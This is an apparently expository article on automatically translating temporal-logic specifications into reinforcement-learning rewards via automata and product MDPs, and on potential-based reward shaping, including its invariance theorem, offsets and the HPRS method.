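# Turning formal specifications into rewards that any reinforcement learning algorithm can use

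## Rewards, specifications and what it means to fit any learning algorithm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, acts in an environment whose workings it does not know and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many trials, it changes its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The method has produced superhuman players of board games and controllers for robots, but someone must first write the reward function. This is hard because an engineer usually wants to specify a whole course of events, such as "return to the charger again and again and never enter the danger zone", while an ordinary reward function scores one step at a time.

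A formal specification states such a requirement in a logic with an exact meaning, so that every possible run of the system either satisfies it or does not. Reward translation is the attempt to produce rewards from the specification automatically. In *Mungojerrie*, a paper on a software tool for testing such translations, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021) compare writing rewards by hand to programming in assembly language, and translation to compiling. A compiler is useful only if the compiled program does what the source text means, and it is surprisingly hard to make rewards match their specification in the same way.

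### The environment and the learner

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), written $(S, A, s_0, P)$. Its states and actions form the finite sets $S$ and $A$, every run begins in state $s_0$, and taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$. The learner knows $S$, $A$ and $s_0$ but not $P$. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) describe the learner's access to the environment as a simulator with two functions. The function reset() returns the environment to $s_0$, and step($a$) performs action $a$, draws the next state according to $P$ and returns it. The simulator may be a computer program or a robot, and in both cases the learner observes sampled states but not their probabilities. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using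 Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out that the learner does not even know which transitions are possible.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it maps the whole history so far to a probability distribution over actions. A positional policy depends only on the current state. A finite MDP has only finitely many positional policies that never randomise, and many correctness proofs in this field use this fact.

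There are two common ways to turn an endless stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$ into a single score. The discounted sum multiplies each reward by a power of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the limit-average takes the long-run reward per step:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_i\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} r_i\Big].$$

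(The definition uses lim inf because the average may not converge under some policies.) The discounted sum gives little weight to the distant future. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of the same reward now. The limit-average, in contrast, ignores any finite stretch of time, so a learner could waste its first million steps without lowering its score.

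Q-learning is the textbook algorithm for discounted rewards, and a convenient sample of the whole family. It keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ it adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big),$$

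where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The learned policy picks the action with the highest entry in the current row.

This update rule does not depend on where $r$ came from or what the states consist of, so we can make a learner pursue a specification without changing the rule. A translation is algorithm-independent if it changes only the states (with the actions available in them) and the rewards. This does not guarantee that every algorithm will do well on the translated problem. Tabular Q-learning and deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, can both run on the same translated problem. But Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues note in *LTL and Beyond* that tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if it keeps visiting every state-action pair forever, while deep Q-networks have no such guarantee and can diverge.

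### The patrol in temporal logic

Connecting a logic to an MDP requires a labelling function $L$, which lists the basic propositions that hold in each state. For a patrolling robot, two propositions are enough: *charge*, which is true at the charger, and *danger*, which is true in the danger zone.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines such propositions with the ordinary connectives (not, and, or) and with operators about time. $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the next step, and $\psi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$ that $\psi$ holds until $\varphi$ does, which must happen at some point. From "until" one gets $\mathsf{F}\varphi$, "eventually $\varphi$", and then $\mathsf{G}\varphi$, "always $\varphi$", as $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$. The patrol requirement becomes

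$$\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{charge}\ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{danger}.$$

The combination $\mathsf{GF}$ means that at every moment the robot is either at the charger or will visit it later, so it visits infinitely many times. There is no deadline for the next visit, so a robot that charges at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies the formula just as fully as one that charges every minute. The value of a policy is its satisfaction probability, the chance that a run under that policy satisfies the formula.

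LTL formulas differ a great deal in how much of a run one must watch before knowing the verdict. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a classic hierarchy of seven classes, and express some standard control exercises in it. These are the kinds of property that matter most for rewards:

| Property | Example | What a finite stretch of a run can settle |
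|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon | $a \wedge \mathsf{X}a$: $a$ holds now and at the next step | Everything, after a fixed number of steps |
| Reachability | $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal}$: a weak car gets up the hill at last | Success, but not failure |
| Safety | $\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{up}$: a pole on a cart never falls | Failure, but not success |
| Recurrence | $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{charge}$: the robot keeps returning to the charger | Neither |
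| Persistence | $\mathsf{FG}\,\mathit{up}$: a pendulum swings up and from some point on stays up | Neither |

The patrol formula combines a recurrence property with a safety property. The robot violates the formula as soon as it enters the danger zone, but no finite observation can prove that the formula holds or that the robot will never charge again.

### From formula to automaton

Whether the patrol has already failed depends on the past, and the robot's present position does not record the past. Something has to remember. For LTL the standard memory is a Büchi automaton: a finite set of states $Q$ with a starting state $q_0$, transitions that fire according to the labels of the run, and a subset of those transitions marked as accepting. The automaton accepts a run if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. (Bozkurt and colleagues, like several others, mark accepting states instead.)

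The automaton for the patrol needs only two states, *safe* and *trap*. From *safe*, a label containing *danger* leads to *trap*, and no transition leaves *trap*. A label with *charge* but not *danger* returns to *safe* along the one accepting transition, and any other label returns to *safe* along a non-accepting one. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses this kind of automaton for a formula of the same shape.

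That automaton is deterministic, meaning that each label leaves exactly one possible next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express all of LTL. For example, they cannot recognise the persistence property $\mathsf{FG}\,a$, because they would have to detect the moment from which $a$ holds forever, and no finite observation identifies it. One remedy is a Rabin automaton, which stays deterministic but has a more complicated acceptance condition. This condition uses pairs of transition sets. For at least one pair, the run must take transitions from one set infinitely often and from the other only finitely often. Hahn and colleagues gave examples in 2018 in which rewards based on such pairs lead the learner to the wrong policy. The other remedy, which most of the field adopted, is to allow strictly limited nondeterminism. The chapter on LTL in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision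 Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also takes this approach.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton has two parts. The second is deterministic, contains all the accepting transitions and has no way back to the first. In the version that Bozkurt and colleagues use, the only nondeterministic choices are jumps from the first part to the second, called $\epsilon$-moves, which consume no label. Their example is $\mathsf{FG}\,a \vee \mathsf{FG}\,b$, "eventually always $a$, or eventually always $b$". The automaton stays in $q_0$, whatever labels it reads, until it takes an $\epsilon$-move. One $\epsilon$-move leads to $q_1$, and taking it amounts to guessing that $a$ will hold from then on, because $q_1$ accepts only an unbroken sequence of $a$. Another leads to $q_2$, which does the same for $b$.

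The learner decides when to take an $\epsilon$-move, since each one is given to it as an extra action. It cannot undo a wrong move within an episode, but it can choose differently after a reset. If it takes the move too early, the automaton may reject a run that satisfies the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that this does not affect the optimum, because some other policy produces the same path and takes the $\epsilon$-move at the right time.

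Unrestricted guessing can make the probability of acceptance lower than the probability of satisfying the specification. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give an automaton that accepts every sequence of the letters $a$ and $b$, but only by correctly predicting each next letter. If a fair coin chooses the letters, the automaton accepts with probability 0, although the language it describes has probability 1. They call an automaton good for MDPs if, in every MDP, the best achievable probability of acceptance equals the best achievable probability of satisfying the specification. The limit-deterministic automata produced by the usual constructions have this property.

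Two automata can both be good for MDPs but differ in how well they support learning. Hahn and colleagues showed this in *Mungojerrie* with two automata for $\mathsf{FG}\,x \vee \mathsf{GF}\,y$. The environment had 108 decision points in two long chains, and the learner entered one of the chains at random. One chain shows many $x$ at first and only $y$ later, and the other does the reverse. After 2,000 episodes, Q-learning with one automaton reliably found a policy with satisfaction probability 1. With the other, which makes it easy to commit to "always $x$" too soon, it mostly ended up at 0.5. This was a small tabular experiment from 2021, designed to provoke the problem.

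### The product, and the wrapper that simulates it

Pairing each environment state $s$ with each automaton state $q$ gives the product MDP. An ordinary action moves both halves at once:

$$(s,q)\;\xrightarrow{\;a\;}\;(s',q')\ \text{ with probability } P(s,a,s'),\qquad q'=\delta(q,L(s')),$$

where $\delta$ is the automaton's transition function. An $\epsilon$-move changes $q$ and leaves $s$ where it is. (Some papers feed the automaton $L(s)$, the label of the state the robot is leaving. This shifts everything by one step and is otherwise harmless.)

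The current state of the product contains all the history that matters, so positional policies on pairs $(s,q)$ suffice for the best possible satisfaction probability. Such a policy is a finite-memory policy in the original environment. An end component is a part of an MDP in which a policy can stay forever while visiting all of it, and with probability 1 every run eventually settles in one. For a suitable automaton, the highest satisfaction probability is therefore the highest probability of reaching an end component that contains an accepting transition and then taking that transition infinitely often. If $P$ were known, graph algorithms could find these components and linear programming could maximize the probability of reaching them, but the learner does not know $P$ and needs rewards instead.

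It does not need the product as an explicit object, however. A thin layer of software around the environment, a wrapper, is enough:

1. On reset, the wrapper resets the environment and sets the automaton to $q_0$.
2. When the learner chooses an ordinary action, the wrapper passes it on, receives $s'$, looks up $L(s')$ and advances the automaton to $q'$.
3. When the learner chooses an $\epsilon$-move, the wrapper advances the automaton and leaves the environment alone.
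4. In either case it computes a reward and returns it together with the new pair.

*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) first defines the product of the model and the automaton as if the probabilities were known, then drops that assumption because the learner can explore the product on the fly. *Mungojerrie* also works this way. Its interpreter runs the model and automaton side by side behind an interface modelled on OpenAI Gym, a common toolkit for learning environments. After learning, a model checker computes the true probability that the learned strategy satisfies the specification. In one demonstration, a gambler starts with 5 units, tries to reach 7, and quits if her wealth drops to 1 for the second time. Q-learning found a strategy that succeeds with probability 5/7 and never lets her wealth reach 1.

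The difficulty lies in step 4, because a Büchi automaton doesn't output numbers, whereas a reward machine does. Alur and colleagues define a reward machine as a tuple $(U, u_0, \delta_u, \delta_r)$, consisting of a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a rule $\delta_u$ that updates the machine state, and a rule $\delta_r$ that assigns a reward function to each machine state. With a single machine state, it is an ordinary reward function. With two, it can reward a delivery only if a pick-up came before. For tasks that finish, a formula is easy to turn into a reward machine. Camacho and colleagues translate the formula into a finite automaton and give a reward when the automaton accepts. A patrol task has no such moment, so any reward must come during the run, while it is still undecided whether the run satisfies the formula.

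### What a translation may use

Alur and colleagues make precise what it means to translate a specification without knowing the environment. In the simplest case the MDP stays as it is. The translation is a computable function that takes the states, the actions, the starting state, the labelling function and the formula $\varphi$, and returns a new objective $\varphi'$ based on rewards. It preserves optimality if

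$$\Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal{M},\varphi') \subseteq \Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal{M},\varphi) \quad\text{for every transition function } P,$$

where $\Pi_{\text{opt}}$ is the set of optimal policies. The translator has to commit to $\varphi'$ before anyone knows $P$, and the inclusion has to hold whatever $P$ turns out to be.

Most real constructions change the MDP as well, if only by adding the automaton. For these Alur and colleagues define a step-wise sampling-based reduction. Every state $z$ of the new MDP has a state $\beta(z)$ of the old one stored inside it. The probability that a new action $c$ leads from $z$ to $z'$ must have the form

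$$P_{\text{new}}(z,c,z') = q_1(z,c,z') + \sum_{a\in A}\alpha(a \mid z,c)\;P\big(\beta(z),a,\beta(z')\big)\;q_2(z,c,a,z').$$

The formula describes a wrapper. With a probability fixed by $q_1$, the wrapper moves to a new state without touching the environment. Otherwise it draws a real action from $\alpha$, performs it, and uses $q_2$ to choose among the new states that contain the result. The translator must choose $q_1$, $q_2$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ without reference to $P$, which enters only through an actual call to step. The product with a reward machine is the simplest case: $q_1$ is zero, $\alpha$ passes the action through, and $q_2$ updates the machine. In an $\epsilon$-move, $q_1$ has all the probability and the wrapper doesn't call step. A wrapper may also end the run with probability 0.01 before each step, but it may not set that probability according to the rarest transition in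 the environment, because that would require knowing $P$. Several well-known constructions break this rule because they have a parameter that must be close enough to 1, and how close depends on $P$.

The criterion for reductions is the same as before, except that a map $f$ now turns policies for the new MDP into policies for the old one, and $f$ must send every optimal policy to an optimal policy. The converse need not hold, so a translation may rank some satisfying policies above others, for instance those that charge more often, as long as everything it ranks at the top is also optimal for the formula. Adding rewards through potential functions gives a stronger guarantee, because it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The criterion also doesn't cover policies that are only close to optimal, which are what learners mostly produce.

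### Three claims that papers tend to run together

"Correct" can mean at least three things here. One is optimality preservation, which means that any exact solution to the translated problem is a best policy for the specification. This is a property of the translated problem and doesn't involve learning.

An algorithm converges in the limit if the values of its successive policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ approach the best achievable value with probability 1. A translation can preserve optimality and still produce a problem on which an algorithm's convergence proof fails. For example, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) lists five assumptions behind one limit-average learning algorithm, among them that every state can be reached from every other. A robot's building may well satisfy this assumption, but the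 building's product with the patrol automaton does not if the danger zone is reachable, because no path leads out of *trap*.

A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") adds a number. In the version of Alur and colleagues, an algorithm has it if there is a function $h$ such that, for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $p$, with probability at least $1-p$ the algorithm outputs at most

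$$N = h\big(|S|,\,|A|,\,|\varphi|,\,1/p,\,1/\varepsilon\big)$$

policies that fall more than $\varepsilon$ short of the optimum. Yang and colleagues require instead that the policy learned from $N$ samples be within $\varepsilon$ of the best with high probability, and that $N$ grow only polynomially. In both versions $P$ is missing from the list of things $N$ may depend on, so one can work out the bound before the first experiment. Convergence in the limit offers nothing of the sort: the policy will be good one day, and no one can say whether that day has come.

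Efficient PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but combining one with an optimality-preserving translation does not give a PAC guarantee for the specification. The algorithm returns a policy that is nearly optimal in reward, and such a policy may be far from optimal in satisfaction probability. A better proof would not fix this for LTL formulas without a finite horizon, because no algorithm can give a PAC guarantee across all environments for any such formula.

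### Common assumptions

The constructions share some assumptions. The labelling function must be correct. If a faulty sensor reports *charge* in a corridor, the robot will learn to patrol the corridor even if the specification is translated perfectly. Camacho and colleagues note that a programmer may have to build this function by hand, for example when the raw state consists of pixels. The learner must also observe the full state, including the automaton's state, and most proofs require $S$ and $A$ to be finite. Many experiments with neural networks and continuous control do not meet that last condition, so the theorems motivate those experiments more than they guarantee the results. Resets are also a common assumption, but Kazemi and colleagues avoid them because they argue that a task meant to run forever should not depend on starting over.

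### The patrol example

In the introduction to their 2018 paper, Hahn and colleagues describe a choice between two policies that makes a good test for any reward translation. One policy is guaranteed to produce an accepting transition every ten steps. The other has two equally likely outcomes: it produces an accepting transition at every step, or it never produces one.

This can be modelled as an MDP for the patrolling robot with thirteen states. From the dock, the action *loop* leads into a ring of ten cells with a charger in the tenth, so accepting transitions always come at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on. The action *gamble* leads with probability ½ to a cell with its own charger, where the robot stays and every step from the first onwards is accepting. With probability ½ it leads to a cell with no charger and no exit. The robot has no choices to make after the first, and it cannot reach a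 danger zone. The satisfaction probability is 1 for *loop* and ½ for *gamble*, so the specification ranks *loop* first, however rarely the robot charges on that route.

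## Adding rewards without changing the best policy

A patrolling robot that starts out knowing nothing may wander for a long time before it first reaches the charger. If it earns a reward only there, its early experience gives it no reason to prefer one corridor to another. Reward shaping can address this by adding small rewards for progress along the way, but it can easily teach the wrong task. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned rewards on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

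*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the paper that solved this problem, simplifies the bicycle example to four positions in a row, with the goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose we add 3 for every step to the right. A step right followed by a step left then gives $-1+3-1=1$, so without discounting, a cyclist who goes back and forth for long enough gets more reward than by reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step to the left fixes this, because each round trip then gives −2, as it did before we added the bonus.

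### Why the added rewards cancel

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this repair into a theorem in 1999. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the patrol example, one could give the dock potential 0 and the $k$-th cell of the ring potential $k$. With $\gamma = 1$, every step towards the charger then earns 1 and the step from the charger back to the first cell costs 9, so a full lap adds nothing. With discounting, the added rewards over the first $T$ steps of a run come to

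$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because every potential in the middle occurs twice with opposite signs. If $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma<1$, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ vanishes as $T$ grows. Every infinite run from $s_0$ therefore gets its old discounted reward minus $\Phi(s_0)$, which the learner cannot influence because it has not acted yet. This lowers the value of every policy by the same constant, so it does not change which policies are best.

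Klassen gives a different proof that starts from the Bellman equation (the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation). Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides turns the equation for the original problem into the equation for the shaped one. He also notes that shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every policy, not only the optimal one, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimum before shaping falls exactly 0.1 short afterwards.

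The argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities or the original rewards, so a wrapper can add $F$ without knowing either, though it does need the learner's discount factor. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As Müller and Kudenko (2025) state it in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, without assumptions about the rewards and transitions, every shaping function guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged is equivalent to a potential-based one.

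Shaping still needs a reward that already expresses the task, so it does not translate a specification. It also preserves that reward's ranking of policies, including any mistakes. In the patrol example, *loop* and *gamble* both start at the dock, so shaping with any potential $\Phi$ subtracts $\Phi(\text{dock})$ from the value of both. If *gamble* has the higher value under the original reward, it has the higher value under the shaped reward by the same margin.

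### What still depends on the learner

The theorem is algorithm-independent in the sense that the set of optimal policies stays the same whichever algorithm one uses. How fast a given algorithm finds one of them is another matter, and for Q-learning there is an exact account of what shaping does. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose table starts out higher by $\Phi$. To see why, let $Q'$ be the shaped learner's table and define $Q(s,a) = Q'(s,a)+\Phi(s)$. The correction that the shaped learner applies is proportional to

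$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q'(s',a')-Q'(s,a) \;=\; r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

and the right-hand side is the correction of an ordinary learner with table $Q$. The two tables stay $\Phi$ apart forever. Within one row they differ by a constant, so any rule that picks actions by comparing entries in a row behaves identically for both.

For a tabular learner, a fixed potential has the same effect as initial guesses of the state values. The ideal guess is the optimal value of each state, which makes every optimal value in the shaped problem zero. The learner then only has to find the actions whose expected shaped reward is zero rather than negative. The optimal values aren't known before learning, so in practice people use rough estimates such as the distance to the goal. A neural network has no table to fill in beforehand, so it is simpler to supply the guesses through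 rewards.

A well-chosen potential doesn't always help much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 comparison on a simulated humanoid robot, found that training converged only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary shaping rewards. However, the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to scaling.

### When an episode ends

The proof assumed that the run goes on forever. If it stops at step $T$, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is left over, and it depends on where the run stopped. Suppose the potential measures closeness to the charger, the danger zone lies right beside the charger, and entering it ends the run. A robot that enters the danger zone keeps almost the full potential, which may be worth more than the task reward it gives up.

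Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, mention the usual fix, which is to set the potential of terminal states to zero. The last step then takes back whatever the learner had accumulated. Müller and Kudenko, relying on a 2017 analysis by Marek Grześ, say the potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts a training episode short. This is easy to overlook because the state at the cut-off may be an ordinary one that had a non-zero potential a moment earlier.

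### Scale and offset

Adding a constant to every potential changes none of the learner's preferences between states. Müller and Kudenko showed that it can nevertheless decide whether Q-learning gets anywhere in a reasonable time. Their analysis concerns the first update of each entry. If all entries start at $Q_{\text{init}}$, the first update raises an entry exactly when

$$r + F(s,s') > (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}.$$

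A helpful potential should satisfy this condition for steps that lead uphill and violate it for all others, so that the learner repeats good moves and drops bad ones after a single try. Whether it does also depends on the original reward and the starting table. Even with the optimal values as the potential, learners on a 25-by-25 grid had not converged after 100,000 steps when their tables started at 1 or −1, while those starting at 0 or 0.01 learned quickly.

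Multiplying the potential by a larger number does not solve this. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the learner's value table starts at zero. A step from state $s$ into the goal then gives a reward of $1-\Phi(s)$, because the goal's potential is zero. If $\Phi(s)$ exceeds 1, this reward is negative, so the learner's first arrival at the goal looks like a mistake. If $\Phi(s)$ is negative, the learner gets a positive reward for ending the episode anywhere. The potentials therefore have to stay between 0 and 1.

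It works better to add an offset of $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds exactly $b$ to the reward of every step between such states. If $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the starting Q-value and $r_\infty$ is the ordinary reward per step, setting $b=(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}-r_\infty$ cancels the influence of both. Müller and Kudenko tested several offsets with starting values of −1, 0 and 1 in grid worlds with a reward only at the goal. Only the offset that matched the starting value led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

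The offset has a drawback at the end of the episode, where the potential must still be zero. If each step carries a penalty of 1, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the table starts at zero, then $b=1$ and the offset lowers all non-terminal potentials by 20. The agent then receives an extra 20 whenever an episode ends, whether it reached the goal or ran out of time. In the grid world with a penalty per step, the agent learned very quickly in some runs with the matching offset, but in others it kept returning to a cell where the time limit had once stopped it.

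Müller and Kudenko repeated the test with deep Q-networks on two standard control tasks. In Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of -1, only offsets of 0 and 1 reliably solved the task, and 1 was best, as the formula predicts. In Cart Pole, where every step gives a reward of 1, offsets of zero or below sped up learning, and positive ones ruined it. These results are consistent with the theorem because the optimal policy was the same throughout, and the learners with the wrong offset did not reach it in the training time available.

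Potentials that vary continuously have another weakness. With positive potentials, a step that improves the potential by less than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$ earns a negative shaping reward. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\Phi(s)=1$, that threshold is about 0.01, so a robot that moves towards its goal in very small steps is penalized. Potentials that grow exponentially reduce the problem, and Müller and Kudenko used them in their main experiments.

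### Safety, target and comfort in one potential

So far a human has had to invent the potential. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, compute it from a list of formal requirements. They call the method HPRS, and their running example is a model race car that has to drive one lap. The specification language has four operators, each applied to a condition of the form $f(s)\ge 0$:

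- "ensure" means that the condition holds throughout the episode (the car never touches a wall). These are the safety requirements.
- "achieve" and "conquer" mean that the condition holds at some time, or from some time on until the end. Every task has exactly one such requirement, the target (here, completing the lap).
- "encourage" means that the condition should hold as often as possible. These are the comfort requirements, and the car has five: staying near the centre line, a minimum and a maximum speed, gentle steering and smooth control commands.

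Safety requirements rank above target requirements, which rank above comfort requirements. Requirements of the same class are not ranked against each other. An episode counts as a success if it meets the safety and target requirements, regardless of comfort.

The original reward is 1 for each step into a state that meets the target condition and 0 otherwise, and an episode ends when the car violates a safety requirement, reaches its goal or runs out of time. To build the potential, HPRS gives each requirement a score $r(\varphi,s)$ between 0 and 1. A safety requirement scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. The others get partial scores that fall in proportion to the size of the violation. The potential is

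$$\Psi(s)=\sum_{\varphi}\Big(\prod_{\varphi'\text{ ranked above }\varphi} r(\varphi',s)\Big)\,r(\varphi,s).$$

Each score is thus multiplied by the scores of all more important requirements. A car that has hit the wall has potential 0, because its safety score of 0 multiplies every other score. A safe car halfway round the track has a target score of 0.5, so its potential is 1.5 if it meets none of the five comfort requirements and $1+0.5+0.5\cdot 5=4$ if it meets all of them. A weighted sum with fixed weights would give smooth steering the same credit whether or not the car was crashing.

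Berducci and colleagues trained policies on five simulated tasks with one deep reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic. They compared HPRS with experts' handwritten rewards for each task and with several automatic alternatives. One alternative, TLTL, scores the whole episode by how strongly it satisfies a single temporal formula, and another, BHNR, does this over a sliding window. Both give partial credit, but neither is potential-based. The other alternatives are weighted sums. The table gives the share of test episodes that met both the safety and the target requirements, with 50 episodes for each trained policy.

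| Reward | Driving a lap | Following a car | Lunar lander | Walking robot | Walking robot, rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPRS | 73% | 99% | 91% | 96% | 85% |
| Written by experts | 74% | 97% | 72% | 99% | 29% |
| Weighted sum, safety heaviest | 75% | 81% | 91% | 43% | 3% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 69% | 73% | 91% | 40% | 3% |
| TLTL | 32% | 12% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| BHNR | 0% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 0% |

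HPRS ranks at or near the top in every test, and on rough ground it beats the other methods by a wide margin. The driving policies also worked on real one-tenth-scale cars. These 2021 results come from a single learning algorithm, so they are little evidence of how well HPRS works with others.

How far the invariance theorem covers these experiments is less clear. Berducci and colleagues state it for undiscounted episodes and add the plain difference $\Psi(s')-\Psi(s)$, but they trained with $\gamma=0.99$. The sum then no longer telescopes. For an episode of $T$ steps a short calculation gives

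$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\Psi(s_{t+1})-\Psi(s_t)\big) = -\Psi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Psi(s_t)+\gamma^{T-1}\Psi(s_T).$$

Leaving out $-\Psi(s_0)$, the weights on the right add up to 1, so the learner receives a weighted average of the potential along its run. This creates an incentive that can outweigh the original reward. In the driving task, the potential goes up to 7, while completing the lap gives a reward of 1. Even without discounting, the final potential $\Psi(s_T)$ would remain, because the definition does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode.

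This bears on another experiment, in which they trained policies with and without the comfort requirements. In the driving task, the share of time with smooth control rose from 32% to 70% when comfort was included, and the share within the maximum speed rose from 36% to 99%. The share above the minimum speed fell from 89% to 48%, so the car had mostly learned to drive slowly. If the theorem applied exactly, comfort could not change which policies are optimal, since the original reward ignores it. It could only influence which of several equally good policies the learner finds, or how far it gets before training stops. A simpler explanation is that the weighted average rewarded the learner for comfort, which may be what an engineer wants but isn't policy invariance.

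A later version, in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022), uses the correct discounted term $\gamma\Psi(s')-\Psi(s)$. It also removes safety from the potential and imposes it as a separate limit on expected cost. Shaping doesn't change which policy within that limit is best, because it lowers every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect the costs.

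### Potentials over automaton states

HPRS uses only the current state of the environment. In tasks with several stages, progress also depends on what has already happened. In a small example from Ng and colleagues' 1999 experiments, a learner on a grid had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. The state recorded the flags collected so far, and the potential was an estimate of the remaining steps based on how many had been collected.

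Camacho and colleagues derive the potential automatically from a reward machine. They treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the learner can choose any transition, and compute the best discounted reward $v^*(q)$ obtainable from each machine state $q$. This needs no knowledge of the environment. The potential is $\Phi(s,q)=-v^*(q)$.

The minus sign has odd consequences in the paper's example, where a robot has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward is 1 on delivery, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The potential is −0.9 at the start, −1 once the robot has the coffee, and 0 after either delivery or a spoiled decoration. Stepping on a decoration at the start thus earns an immediate 0.9, and fetching the coffee earns nothing. But the robot gains no advantage from stepping on a decoration, because the telescoping sum adds the same total, $-\Phi$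 of the starting state, to every course of action. If the robot wanders forever without fetching the coffee or stepping on a decoration, it gets 0.09 per step, and the discounted sum of that is also 0.9. If it fetches the coffee at once and delivers it one step later, it gets $0.9\cdot(1+1)=1.8$, which is the original 0.9 plus the same 0.9.

Camacho and colleagues tested the shaping on sets of tasks in three environments, with 30 runs in each. It improved learning considerably in the two grid worlds, which used tabular learning, but made no difference in the third environment, which had continuous motion and used neural networks. All these comparisons used QRM, which updates its estimates for every state of the reward machine after each step, so they don't show how much the shaping would help an algorithm that doesn't use the reward machine this way.

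The theorem still applies to a potential that depends on the machine's state, even though the potential changes during an episode. As Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, such a potential is a fixed function on the enlarged state, and the theorem applies there. These potentials help when the specification has intermediate stages. They help little with the patrol formula, because its automaton has only the states *safe* and *trap*, so the potential is the same in every safe cell, however near the charger is.

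### Shaping the average reward

Discounting is an awkward fit for tasks that never end, so the limit-average reward may be preferable for them. If the potential $\Phi$ on states is bounded, the added rewards $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ telescope to $\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$ after $n$ steps. Dividing by $n$ sends this difference to zero as $n$ grows, so the added rewards don't change any policy's average.

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) uses potentials $\Phi(s,a)$ that depend on the action as well as the state, so that the shaping can favor some actions over others. This shifts the learned values by a different amount for each action, so the learner has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before it compares them. Because the guarantee requires this change in how the learner picks actions, the method is not strictly algorithm-independent.

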